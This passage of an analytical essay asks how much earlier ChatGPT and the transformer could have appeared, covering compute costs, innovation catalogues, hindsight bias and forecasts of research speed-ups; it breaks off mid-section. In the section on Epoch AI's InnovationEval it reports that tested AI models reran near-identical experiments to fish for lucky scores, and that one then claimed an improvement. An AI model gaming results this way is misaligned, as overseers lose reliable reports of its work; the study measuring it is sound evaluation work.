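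InstructGPT provides the best evidence that RLHF would have shown a benefit on small models. Its smallest version had 1.3 billion parameters, fewer than GPT-2. If it was pretrained on 300 billion tokens, like the largest GPT-3, its pretraining took about 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, close to Epoch AI's figure for GPT-2. People still preferred its answers to those of the full-sized GPT-3 when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. A team with the right training method could therefore have seen a large effect on a model the size of GPT-2.

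Training the small model did involve larger ones. The reward model that scored its answers had more than four times as many parameters. About 80 per cent of the prompts used to train the reward model, and all those used for reinforcement learning, came from customers trying early versions of InstructGPT. When the project began, customers seldom submitted instructions of this kind, so contractors had to write them. A team working only with GPT-2 would have had to write nearly all of its prompts itself, since few people had a practical use for that model.

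Part of the improvement was also in the style of the answers. On a test of truthfulness, RLHF raised the larger models' scores, but the 1.3-billion-parameter version scored slightly worse than an untuned GPT-3 of the same size. Researchers could probably have developed the method on small models and seen that people liked the results, but they would have had a much harder time seeing that it could produce a generally useful assistant.

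### How much earlier ChatGPT could have come

Schulman has suggested that a few people with full hindsight could probably have reached the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, in 2018 or 2019, according to TeamDay's *John Schulman*, a web summary of his interviews. His example was nanoGPT, a small GPT program that one person wrote and that runs on one machine. In a second summary, TeamDay concludes that the barrier was knowledge and conviction, not compute or team size.

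That conclusion goes further than Schulman's remark. A few people can write the program, but somebody still has to pay for the pretraining. At the supercomputer prices assumed earlier, training GPT-3 would have cost about $5 million in 2018, and GPT-3.5 was a stronger model. Later methods would have reduced the cost, and a rich sponsor could have paid it. But full hindsight includes the results of years of experiments, many of them on models that did not exist in 2018.

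Training a model just to hold a conversation takes much less computing power. *nanochat* (Willison, 2025) describes a program by Karpathy that does this in four hours on eight rented H100 chips, for about $100. At 40 per cent utilisation, that is roughly 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, slightly less than Google used to train its large language model of 2016. Willison calls the resulting model's conversation "almost coherent". So hardware did not rule out a chatbot in 2016, but this one would have been a curiosity, and its training method depends on much later work.

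From May 2020, OpenAI had both a capable base model and a tested method, so the remaining work could have been done fairly quickly. On a cluster able to train GPT-3 in a month, InstructGPT's reinforcement learning would have taken about half a day. If a ranking took ten minutes and a written answer fifteen, 40 contractors working full time could have produced all the human data in about eight weeks. Several rounds of data collection and training, with time to write software and fix mistakes, might have taken six months to a year. The preference study based on GPT-2 came seven months after GPT-2 itself, which suggests a similar pace.

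Schulman instead described to Patel a gradual change of mind. Schulman was not convinced after GPT-2 that language models would change everything, and redirected the team's work only after GPT-3. OpenAI first concentrated on models that followed instructions. A project on answering questions with a web browser then persuaded Schulman's group that the next version should be conversational, since people naturally ask follow-up questions. GPT-3.5 finished training in early 2022, and the group worked on chat for most of that year. When GPT-4 finished training in August, people turned to that model and forgot about chat for a while.

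Using conversation as the format mattered a good deal and required no extra compute. Contractors had struggled with the vague task of completing a text helpfully, but they had an intuitive sense of how a helpful robot should behave. This made their data more consistent and gave the model a steadier character. Somebody could have thought of using conversation in 2020. Google had already built chatbots, though mainly for entertainment.

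If researchers had seen all this at once, an assistant based on GPT-3 could have been ready between late 2020 and mid-2021, a year and a half to two years before ChatGPT. It would have been less accurate and worse at programming, and might have attracted far fewer users. If ChatGPT needed GPT-3.5 to succeed, it could have been released only about six months earlier, unless OpenAI had also trained that model sooner. A reasonable guess is that better or faster thinking could have saved about a year.

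Faster thinking alone might have saved less time than that. OpenAI's researchers already had the method and the model, and some of the delay came from doubts about whether a chatbot was worth the effort. Someone who thought 50 times faster but shared those doubts would have had no reason to start sooner.

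## How much computing it takes to find an idea

Most of the estimates so far are of the computing power needed to use a known method. Whether a clever researcher could have found that method on much older machines also depends on how much computing power the experiments needed to find it would have used.

### What 36 innovations cost

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examined whether legal limits on compute would slow the search for better methods. The study covers 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total training compute of all the models in the paper that introduced it. Where possible, Barnett also calculated the combined peak speed of the chips used.

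The transformer's experiments used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and ran on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. At 25 per cent utilisation, they would have taken about three weeks. A single H100 could now do the same arithmetic in just over a day, for about $40 in rent.

| Innovation | Year | What it does | FLOP | Peak speed, in H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | 2015 | Splits rare words into common fragments | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02 |
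| Transformer | 2017 | Replaces recurrence with attention | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 0.09 |
| PTD-P | 2021 | Divides a large model among many chips | Negligible | 480 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | Computes attention with less movement of data | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.6 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | Balance model size against amount of text | 1.1 × 10²³ | Unknown |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | Trains a model to predict several tokens ahead | 3.9 × 10²³ | Unknown |

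A quarter of the innovations, nine in all, needed a negligible number of FLOP. Most of these perform the same calculation more efficiently. Since the result is mathematically identical, researchers can check the method with a few training steps instead of training a whole model. Those few steps may still require many chips. PTD-P's developers used about 1,500 of Nvidia's A100 chips, so a small laboratory could not have run the test, even though it took few FLOP.

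Among the other innovations, the FLOP used grew about 2.5-fold a year (95 per cent confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). Speed per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so the money spent on computing for each innovation roughly doubled annually. Two explanations fit this trend. The ideas that needed the least computing may have been found first, or researchers may have run bigger experiments because they had bigger machines. Barnett did find that experiments on faster hardware used more FLOP.

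Barnett then counted how many innovations would have stayed within a cap on computing. About half used no more FLOP than GPT-2's training run, and about half used no more hardware than eight H100s. Barnett concluded that caps alone are unlikely to dramatically slow progress in methods.

The share of innovations that fit under the compute cap fell sharply after 2022. Epoch AI puts GPT-2's training compute at 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP. By that figure, 17 of the 22 innovations from before 2023 fit under the cap, but only three of the 14 later ones clearly do, and two of those three needed negligible FLOP. The estimate that half of the innovations needed no more than eight H100s is probably too high, because Barnett had no hardware figure for 13 innovations, ten of which used more than 10²² FLOP. But the hardware limit is loose for anyone willing to wait, since eight H100s at 40 per cent utilisation would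 match GPT-2's training compute in a week and reach about 10²³ FLOP in a year.

### Compute used and compute required

Barnett's totals leave out unreported failures, the earlier research each paper built on, and later work confirming that the method also worked in larger models. Failures alone could multiply the computing required. If 40 ideas failed for each one that succeeded, and testing each took as much computing as testing the transformer, the search would take about 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, nearly as much as training GPT-2.

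Researchers with smaller machines could still have found these ideas with less compute than the totals, because they would have trained smaller models and stopped unpromising runs sooner. The smaller of the two main transformers took only a twelfth of the paper's total compute, and it already beat the best earlier single model on English-to-German translation. Someone who only wanted to know whether attention could replace recurrence might have stopped there. But the transformer's gain depends on scale, so a much smaller test might not have shown it.

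Barnett also suspects that scarcity would have led researchers to look for methods that need little computing to develop and are useful in small models. The catalogue can't show what they would have found. It also covers only pretraining, so it gives no figure for RLHF.

### The case for skill

Sutskever thinks modest experiments are now enough to prove an idea. In the interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he told Patel that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research, 2020 to 2025 was an age of scaling, and research now matters most again. He said that once scaling worked, everyone began doing the same thing, which left "more companies than ideas".

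The hardware figures support him on the transformer. He said it used at most 64 GPUs, which he compared to about two of today's, and 64 P100s have a lower combined peak speed than one H100.

Sutskever applied the same reasoning to SSI, which had raised $3 billion. He argued that larger rivals spend much of their money on serving customers and building products, and divide the rest among many projects. Patel objected that OpenAI was reportedly spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments, more than SSI's total funding. Sutskever answered that what matters is how a company uses its compute. This may be true, but no one can tell until SSI produces a result.

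In June 2026 an OpenAI employee known as roon went much further, saying that some researchers make 10,000 times more progress per unit of compute. Rohan Pandey replied that confirming breakthroughs at scale still takes compute.

Differences of that size do occur between projects. In Barnett's catalogue, multi-token prediction used nearly 10,000 times as many FLOP as the transformer, though the transformer changed the field far more. But a ratio between projects doesn't measure the researchers' skill. Suppose 10,000 equally able researchers each test one idea with the same small amount of compute, and only one idea works. The researcher who tested it made all of the progress with a ten-thousandth of the total compute, but only by luck. We could credit the difference to skill only if the same people succeeded repeatedly, or predicted which ideas would work before anyone tested them.

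Pandey's reply would hold even if roon's number were right. A gifted researcher may need very few experiments to find a method, but other people will want to see it work in a large model before they use it in an expensive training run. Skill reduces the computing needed to find a method much more than the computing needed to convince others.

### Choosing among too many ideas

Sholto Douglas, who worked on Google's Gemini models, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024 that researchers have long lists of ideas and that the hard part is deciding "under very imperfect information" which ones to pursue. This is nearly the opposite of Sutskever's account. Researchers try an idea at several model sizes, plot the results and judge whether the improvement will continue. Sometimes it doesn't, and a change that helps a small model can harm a large one. Douglas said that working out why takes a surprising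 amount of the effort.

This is why Douglas thought a laboratory could not rely on small experiments. A team that keeps improving small models may drift towards methods that don't scale, so it has to train large ones regularly to check whether its methods still work. In the same conversation, Trenton Bricken, who studied the inner workings of Anthropic's models, compared the field's trial-and-error search for better designs to evolution.

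Douglas said that compute and taste, meaning good judgement about what to try, limited progress more than engineering labour did. Douglas wondered why it was so hard for Google to put more of its around 180,000 employees to work on Gemini if the research was so valuable. The best researchers Douglas had seen were ruthless about priorities and could run small experiments very quickly.

Douglas guessed that ten times the compute would make the Gemini programme about five times as fast. If progress rises as a power of compute, his guess implies an exponent of about 0.7, higher than the 0.5 that Patel suggested on the spot. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an exponent of 0.45, so the same increase in compute would make progress only 2.8 times as fast. Douglas's and Tadepalli's figures are both assumptions about how research works, and neither comes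 from an experiment in which a laboratory received more chips and nothing else changed.

Douglas's account does not mean the field is limited only by computing power. If researchers with better judgement would pick out the right ideas sooner on the same chips, the field is idea-limited by the definition given earlier. That is true even though researchers already have more ideas than they can test and would gain little from having more.

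### What laboratories spend on the search

Company budgets suggest that testing ideas is expensive. Denain and Wu found that final training runs took up less than a quarter of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. The OpenAI figure matters most because the company was at the frontier and had fewer results to copy.

The estimate is also rather uncertain. Epoch AI used press reports of documents OpenAI had shown investors in September 2024, which included projections for the last months of the year. The reports gave $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, the latter spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion, for a total of $5 billion. For the final run of GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The low values give a cost of $130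 million and the high values give $1.2 billion, which is still less than a quarter of the $5 billion.

Measuring in dollars also overstates the amount of arithmetic in experiments, because chips sit idle between trial runs and when jobs fail. If experiments used chips half as fully as final runs do, the final runs' share of OpenAI's FLOP would rise from 9.6 to about 17 per cent, which is still a small part of the total.

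These proportions help explain why laboratories have to be selective about which ideas they test. OpenAI's other research and development compute cost about nine times as much as its final runs. One participant in the debate about RLHF guessed that a test takes at least a hundredth of a final run's compute. At that minimum, OpenAI could have afforded at most about 940 tests in 2024, and it could afford fewer in practice because some of the money went to other work. If final runs and budgets grow at the same rate, a richer laboratory can run larger tests but not more of them.

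At a current rental price, the same $4.5 billion would pay for all the transformer paper's experiments about 100 million times. Companies have chosen much larger tests, which suggests that they can no longer learn enough from 2017-sized experiments about the models they want to build. Competition may also lead them to run big tests to save time, or to spend money on projects that a more careful laboratory would drop.

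Compute budgets have since grown a great deal. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's projected compute spending on research and development rose to about $9 billion in 2025, and its later analysis puts the company's 2026 commitments for compute of all kinds at about $50 billion. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The 2026 totals include the cost of serving customers, so readers can't tell from them how much went to experiments. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public be able to track how laboratories allocate their compute.

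### When researchers crowd into one approach

A field with plenty of chips and quick, capable researchers can still miss an idea because nearly everyone is working on something else. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, a study of 7.2 million computer science papers published from 1990 to 2025.

They took the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract and used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly attention was spread across them. The coefficient is zero when every keyword is equally common and approaches one when a few dominate. It was flat until 2017, the year the transformer was introduced, and then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in eight years. Over the same period, AI's share of the papers grew from 40 to over 55 per cent. Reviewers' confidence in their own judgements also fell by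 one point on a five-point scale, which could make it harder for an unfamiliar idea to be judged fairly.

Lu and colleagues also tracked 918,862 moves by researchers between AI, systems and theory, and found that 53.81 per cent ended in AI. About 494,000 moves went into AI and at most 424,000 went out of it, so the net flow was towards AI. That flow was much smaller than the 53.81 per cent might suggest, because the share could have been as high as 50 per cent even if arrivals and departures had balanced.

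The boldest claim is that each breakthrough uses up the ideas needed for the next. To test this, Lu and colleagues counted a noun as an active idea if it appeared in at least ten abstracts in each of two consecutive years, and as dead after three years below that level. After both AlexNet and the transformer, the number of active ideas rose and then fell below the ceiling predicted by a fitted growth curve, with a steeper fall after the transformer.

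Popular AI (2026), in *Study of 7.2 million papers*, objects that counting nouns is not the same as counting ideas, because researchers can describe a new method in old words and a fashionable term may not stand for any discovery. It also points out that computing power, investment and commercial demand grew alongside the transformer, so the study can't show that the transformer caused the narrowing. The claim also fits poorly with two of the study's own results: attention did not narrow after AlexNet, and AI kept producing more new nouns and losing fewer old ones than other fields.

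The evidence for crowding is therefore better than the evidence for exhaustion. Crowding alone could delay a discovery. For example, few people worked on neural networks in the years before AlexNet. Faster chips would not have moved researchers from other methods to neural networks, and neither would faster thinking if they had used it to get further with the methods they already preferred.

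## Hindsight bias in claims that a breakthrough was possible earlier

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an outcome more foreseeable once it is known. Nearly everyone who argues about what earlier researchers could have found already knows which ideas worked, so the bias can affect both sides of the dispute. It can make a method look easy to discover or make the actual date of discovery look inevitable.

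### Fischhoff's experiments

The classic demonstration of hindsight bias is a 1975 paper by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, which a medical journal reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). Students in Israel read roughly 150-word descriptions of events they were unlikely to know about, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and then estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes.

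Fischhoff told some students nothing about the outcome. He told each of the others that one of the four outcomes, chosen at random, had occurred, so most of them were told something false. Students who were told nothing gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57 per cent. False reports also raised estimates, and students told that the Gurkas had won gave that outcome a 38 per cent chance, up from 21 per cent among those told nothing.

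Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind, and reporting an outcome raised the average estimate of its likelihood in every one. It also changed which facts seemed important. Students rated how relevant it was that British officers had become cautious only after heavy setbacks. The average rating was 5.8 out of 7 among those who read of a British victory and 4.3 among those who read no outcome.

Two further experiments tested whether people could set the outcome aside.

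| What students had to estimate | Average rise in the reported outcome's probability |
|---|---|
| How likely each outcome was | 10.8 points |
| What they would have answered without knowing the outcome | 9.2 points |
| What other students, who did not know the outcome, had answered | 8.7 points |

The instruction to ignore the report made no statistically significant difference. The last task resembles asking whether researchers in 2012 would have seen the value of the transformer, because both require guessing how a problem looked to people who did not know the answer.

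FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the work and two failures. The successful one repeated the second experiment with 890 participants. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, and there is no way to convert ten percentage points on a student questionnaire into years of delay in AI.

Fischhoff accepted that learning an outcome can justify some change of mind. The transformer's success is evidence about which designs work, but it is a mistake to assume that people had that evidence before anyone had built a transformer.

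### The search that a rebuild leaves out

One of Fischhoff's explanations is that people who know an outcome reason backwards from it. He compared this to solving a maze from the exit, which hides the places where someone starting at the entrance could get lost. Rebuilds of modern models on old machines have this weakness. The programmer who trained a transformer on a PDP-11 tested one design already known to work. A researcher of the time would have had to search through thousands of possible designs, most of them bad.

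Suppose a design involves ten choices with three plausible options each, making 59,049 combinations. If each choice can be settled separately, about 20 runs are enough. If every choice depends on all the others, a researcher might have to try every combination. At six and a half hours per run, which the first version of the PDP-11 program needed, the search would take less than six days in the first case and about 44 years in the second.

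Real searches fall in between, because some choices affect one another, as the transformer's later refinements do. The example also understates the difficulty of the search, because the researcher would not have known in advance which ten choices mattered.

According to gwern's *You Could've Invented Transformers*, the transformer came from "a huge amount of trial-and-error", so retracing the historical sequence is neither possible nor enlightening. Gwern instead proposes a tutorial with an openly imaginary history. It would begin with counts of short word sequences and fix one weakness at a time. It would next represent words as lists of numbers, so that a model can treat similar words alike, and then add a network that slides along the text to find the same pattern anywhere. Later steps would let distant words affect one another, first with fixed weights and then with weights that depend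 on the words themselves, which leads to attention.

The transformer seems a natural invention in this history because each step improves prediction and has an obvious reason. The steps are easy to follow partly because they use what people learned later. Two of them, dynamic convolutions (2019) and MLP-Mixer (2021), came after the transformer. Gwern intends the history as a teaching device, and adds that even a reader who followed every step would probably still be surprised by what transformers can do at large scale.

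The history also leaves out attractive ideas that led nowhere. One from 2017 was the capsule network, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues at Google developed. Convolutional networks were good at detecting the parts of an object but worse at representing how they fit together. Capsule networks grouped neurons into capsules that could represent a feature's size and position as well as its presence, and each capsule sent its output to the capsules in the next layer that best matched it.

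Air Street Press, the publishing arm of an investment firm, recounts that people called capsule networks "potentially revolutionary" and that the idea inspired a run of research. But choosing the connections between capsules took extra computation, and training was very sensitive to the initial settings. Convolutional networks improved through larger datasets, better hardware and simple techniques such as altering the training images. Capsule networks never performed well enough in practice to justify the additional work.

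Someone choosing a research topic in late 2017 would have had good reasons to pick capsule networks. They addressed a recognised weakness, and one of AlexNet's creators worked on them. Air Street Press also describes the first Hacker News discussion of the transformer paper. Most commenters were interested or admiring, but some expected the paper to be out of date within months, and one asked what it could do for capsule networks.

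Air Street Press argues that the transformer succeeded because it fixed recurrent networks' tendency to lose information from early in a long text, which more computing power could not fix. This may be right, but it was written after the transformer had succeeded. In 2017, the weakness of convolutional networks could also have looked like one that scale would never fix.

### How the actual date comes to look inevitable

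People often cite hindsight bias against claims that an advance could have come earlier. But Fischhoff mainly studied what he called "creeping determinism", the tendency to see whatever happened as more or less bound to happen. Students who had read an outcome gave one of the other outcomes no chance in 11.5 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent among students who had read none.

Creeping determinism makes 2017 seem like the right time for the transformer. Fast GPUs were available, attention had worked well in translation, and the Adam optimizer and residual connections had recently appeared. Each of these helped, but historians could list helpful recent developments for almost any date. If someone had published a similar design in 2015, historians could have pointed to attention and Adam, both from 2014, and treated residual connections as a later refinement.

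Knowing that the transformer works makes an earlier discovery look easier than it would have been, but knowing that it appeared in 2017 also makes an earlier discovery look less possible. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out, so pointing out hindsight bias doesn't help either side without evidence that doesn't depend on knowing the outcome.

### What people wrote at the time

Documents from the period are better evidence of what researchers expected than their later memories. In early 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people to estimate the chances of various events during President Nixon's coming trips to China and the Soviet Union. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had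 not. Researchers interviewed about what they expected ten years earlier could easily make the same error.

Written records avoid this problem but introduce another, because a later reader knows which passages to look for. Sutskever and colleagues' remark in 2011 that brute force might be enough for much better language models now looks correct. To judge how persuasive it should have been at the time, a historian would have to collect the equally confident suggestions from 2011 that failed. It is also hard to interpret an idea's absence from the records, since researchers may never have thought of it or may have tried it and not reported the failure.

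A prediction shows only that someone had the idea. Records are the strongest evidence when they explain a decision, as when LeCun's group described why it had not considered a network like LeNet-5 in 1989.

### Repeated discoveries, long gaps and failed attempts

If several people make the same discovery independently, it probably did not depend on one exceptional mind. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, and asked whether inventions were inevitable. The sociologist Robert Merton later argued that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science. Many discoveries seem to have only one discoverer because others stop work when they see that the result has been published.

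A list of repeated discoveries leaves out the ideas that people could have found but did not. Suppose discoverable ideas have an average of one independent discoverer each over some period, with discoveries occurring at random. Then 26 per cent of the ideas will have two or more discoverers, 37 per cent will have one, and 37 per cent will have none. Repeated discovery is fairly good evidence that an idea was within reach, but a single discovery is only weak evidence that it was not.

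Discoveries of the same idea that cluster in time also suggest that something had recently made it feasible, while discoveries spread over many years, as with backpropagation, suggest that it had been feasible for a long time. A month before the transformer appeared, researchers at Facebook published a translation system that also did without recurrence, using convolutions together with attention. So removing recurrence was probably feasible by 2017. But the two groups had read much of the same research and used similar chips, so they were not fully independent, and the similar timing is little evidence about whether it was feasible in 2012 or 2014.

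Long gaps provide a different kind of evidence, because if everything an invention needed had been available for decades, a missing ingredient cannot explain the delay. The result depends on which ingredients are counted as necessary. If residual connections are counted, the transformer appeared 18 months after the last ingredient, which leaves little delay to explain. If a useful version could have worked without them, the gap is longer. Someone who knows the finished design will tend to include parts of it that weren't needed.

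Counting failed attempts would be the most direct way to measure how much searching a breakthrough required, but most failures go unreported. Some indirect evidence comes from neural architecture search, in which a program generates and tests network designs. Air Street Press notes that people had to define the range of designs very carefully, and that the programs often used a great deal of computing power to rediscover existing designs or alter them slightly. This suggests that good designs are hard to find by brute force, though an automatic search may be much less efficient than a thoughtful researcher.

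### Asking AI models to find a method they have not seen

A more direct test is to give the problem to a capable researcher who does not know the solution. It is hard to find human experts who have never heard of the transformer, but an AI model knows little about work published after its training data ends, so it can be tested on a recent discovery.

Epoch AI tried this with a test called InnovationEval, described in Owen and Bye's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). The hidden answer was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method for improving a language model after pretraining. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* introduced it in January 2026. In SDPO, the model attempts a task, such as a programming problem, and receives detailed feedback. The same model then reads the feedback and recalculates how likely each token of the attempt should have been. Training moves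 the model towards those revised probabilities so that it does better without the feedback. The model can therefore learn from failures even before its first success, which is impossible with methods that use only a right-or-wrong score.

Epoch AI asked Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a post-training method that beat a strong existing one, giving each model 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. The models had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next. If the chips were H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, each model had about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is roughly 100 times what the transformer paper's experiments used, though experiments on present-day language models also need far more compute than those did.

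| Model | Knowledge of SDPO | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | At most 15% of SDPO's gain for the same running time |
| Fable 5 | None | No real improvement |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably memorised | The highest score, from a partial copy of SDPO, but below the original |
| Fable 5.1 | Probably memorised | Tried SDPO, abandoned it and gained little |
| Fable 5 | Received the paper | Below the original |

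On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain. But its method made training much slower, and part of its score came from repeating nearly identical runs until one scored well by luck. Without those repeats, and at equal running time, it achieved 15 per cent. Even that seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. Fable 5 also repeated runs, in its own words "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and then claimed an improvement. Owen and Bye had to check every result.

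These results support the view that a method can be much harder to find than it looks in a finished paper. SDPO takes only a few sentences to explain, yet two of the strongest models of mid-2026 did not find it or anything as good, even with a clear target and a score to measure their progress. Researchers before 2017 had no such target to guide them to the transformer.

Much of the difficulty of SDPO lay in making it work, since even models with knowledge of the method failed to match it. The 15 per cent figure therefore does not measure how hard SDPO was to think of. Fable 5.1 tried SDPO but abandoned it after several bad results. A person who had thought of it independently, without a published paper showing that it could work, would have had even less reason to continue. Some of the ideas that researchers seem to have missed in the past may also have been tried and abandoned.

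The comparison with people is also uneven, because Epoch AI chose SDPO for having succeeded and did not count the many other human attempts that year to improve on the same earlier methods. A fairer comparison would give the task to other human researchers with the same chips, and most of them might fail too. The test has covered only one discovery so far. Owen and Bye expect newer models to do better, since recent ones already score far higher than models from a year earlier would have.

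*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes tests in which AI agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing for each attempt. The papers' own authors graded the results. The agents completed all the engineering without help, but were poor at judging when they had adequately solved a problem. They proposed directions much like those the authors had taken, yet made little progress on the questions themselves, so having the right general idea was evidently not enough.

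### Models trained only on old text

To test an older discovery, researchers need a model with no knowledge of what came later. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that prompting a current model to behave as if its knowledge ended earlier does not reliably remove what it learned from later text. Fischhoff's students also had trouble ignoring the outcome when he asked them to.

Several groups have therefore trained models only on old documents. The largest is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe in *Introducing talkie*. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They propose testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or Alan Turing's 1936 theory of computing machines. They have not reported results from this test, but they did give models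 trained on old text a few example Python programs and ask for new ones. The correct answers were all single lines or small changes to the examples. In one, the model changed a plus sign to a minus, which turned a program that encodes a message into one that decodes it.

In February 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested a harder test, training a model on what people knew in 1911 to see whether it discovers general relativity, which Einstein published in 1915. The programmer Michael Hla has tried something similar with text from before 1900. 张 (2026) reports in the Chinese science newspaper article *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* that Hla gave the model observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once generated a statement that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But the model mostly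 failed, imitating the language of old physics without connecting the facts.

Hla's choice of clues also gave the model some help from hindsight. Hla gave it the photoelectric effect and a thought experiment about a lift that helped lead Einstein to general relativity. A physicist in 1900 had to pick out the important puzzles from many others, and Fischhoff's relevance ratings show how much picking them out depends on knowing the outcome.

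Keeping later knowledge out of the training data is also difficult. Information about the United Nations and the division of Germany leaked into Talkie because some documents were misdated or contained modern introductions. The standard version of Hla's model was trained on some text from after 1900, although *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* describes a stricter version with 3.29 billion parameters. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leaks using 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, measuring how probable each model rates a description of an event and testing whether it can recall the event. A successful discovery is worthless as evidence if later knowledge leaked into the model, but a failure despite that help is stronger evidence than a failure without it.

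These failures still reveal little about deep learning. Talkie is smaller than GPT-3 and was trained on badly transcribed pages, so it may be too weak. General relativity is also an unusual discovery. Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that observations in Einstein's time were too scarce to point to the theory, and that language models cannot make such a leap. The claim about language models may be too strong, since AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in May 2026. The computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan, whom 张 quotes, called the disproof a real conceptual advance, though one that combined existing ideas. The transformer also combined existing ideas, and anyone with suitable chips could have measured whether it worked.

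A better test for the transformer would take a capable model trained only on text from before June 2017 and give it chips to run experiments on. Levine and colleagues used a modern model to judge talkie's answers during its later training, which gave talkie some modern habits. A judge that knew about the transformer might reward steps towards it, so this stage would need care. The test could also vary the amount of computing power. If the model found the transformer with the chips a laboratory had in 2017 but not with those it had in 2012, that would suggest that hardware had limited the search. If it succeeded with both, researchers could probably have found the idea five years earlier.

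## From years of delay to a research speed-up

If an advance could have come five years earlier, it seems that AI systems that think faster than people could speed up research a lot. AI forecasts depend heavily on the size of this speed-up. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier forecast, in significant part because the group now expects smaller research speed-ups before that point.

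A speed-up is the time a series of advances took divided by the time it would have taken with faster thinking. To calculate it from delays measured in years, a forecaster needs to know how the advances depended on one another and what else had to happen before each one.

### Arrival times in a chain of advances

Suppose each advance builds on the one before it. Researchers need time to think of it and time to run experiments, and they can't complete it before its feasibility date. Then:

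arrival = the later of the feasibility date and (previous arrival + thinking time ÷ s + experiment time)

The variable s is thinking speed, with s = 1 for the researchers who did the work. The table shows a hypothetical chain of three advances that starts in 2012.

| Advance | Thinking time | Experiment time | Feasibility date | Arrival at s = 1 | Arrival at s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 years | 1 year | 2010 | 2016 | April 2013 |
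| B | 2 years | 6 months | 2015 | mid-2018 | 2015 |
| C | 2 years | 6 months | 2019 | 2021 | 2019 |

At normal speed the chain takes nine years, and researchers never wait for hardware. A historian would be right to call all three advances idea-limited, since more thinking would have produced each one sooner. But researchers who think ten times as fast still need seven years, a speed-up of only 1.3. They finish the work on B at the start of 2014 and then wait a year for machines that can run it. They wait more than three years for machines that can run C.

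Without the feasibility dates, the same researchers would finish in 2.7 years, a speed-up of 3.3. Even with unlimited thinking speed, the speed-up would be only 4.5, because the experiments would still take two years. An advance limited by ideas at human thinking speed can therefore become limited by compute when thinking is faster.

Adding up the delays is also misleading because they overlap. A late start on A makes B and C late too. A, B and C arrived 6, 3.5 and 2 years after their feasibility dates, for a total of 11.5 years of delay in a chain that lasted nine years.

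Real advances raise the same problem. By the estimates above, the transformer might have come up to five years sooner. The gap between the transformer and GPT-3 could have been a year or two shorter, and the gap between GPT-3 and an assistant like ChatGPT about a year shorter. Subtracting all seven or eight years from ChatGPT's release date gives late 2014 or 2015, which would mean that progress in the decade after AlexNet could have been three to five times as fast. But $10 million would not have paid for GPT-3's training run until about 2016. An assistant built on it would have arrived around 2017, making progress only about twice as fast. A sponsor with $100 million could have avoided the wait, so the speed-up depends on budgets as well as ideas.

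The model also overstates the benefit of faster thinking, because it keeps experiment times fixed. At s = 10, the experiments for B begin in 2013 instead of 2018. If hardware improved at the rate that Cireşan and colleagues described, chips in 2013 were roughly 8 to 20 times slower for the same money than in 2018. Six months of experiments would have taken several years or required a much larger budget.

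The speed-up is also hard to project forwards. Suppose the chain continues with more advances like C, and new hardware makes one of them feasible every two and a half years. Researchers who think ten times as fast use up the backlog of overdue ideas in the first few years. After that, they stay two years ahead of normal researchers but don't produce advances any more often. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that each idea can be found only once, and that AI research has already made some of its easiest gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data.

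### Thinking as a substitute for computing power

In this model, thinking never replaces an experiment. In practice a careful researcher may learn as much from one well-designed experiment as a careless one learns from ten. Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

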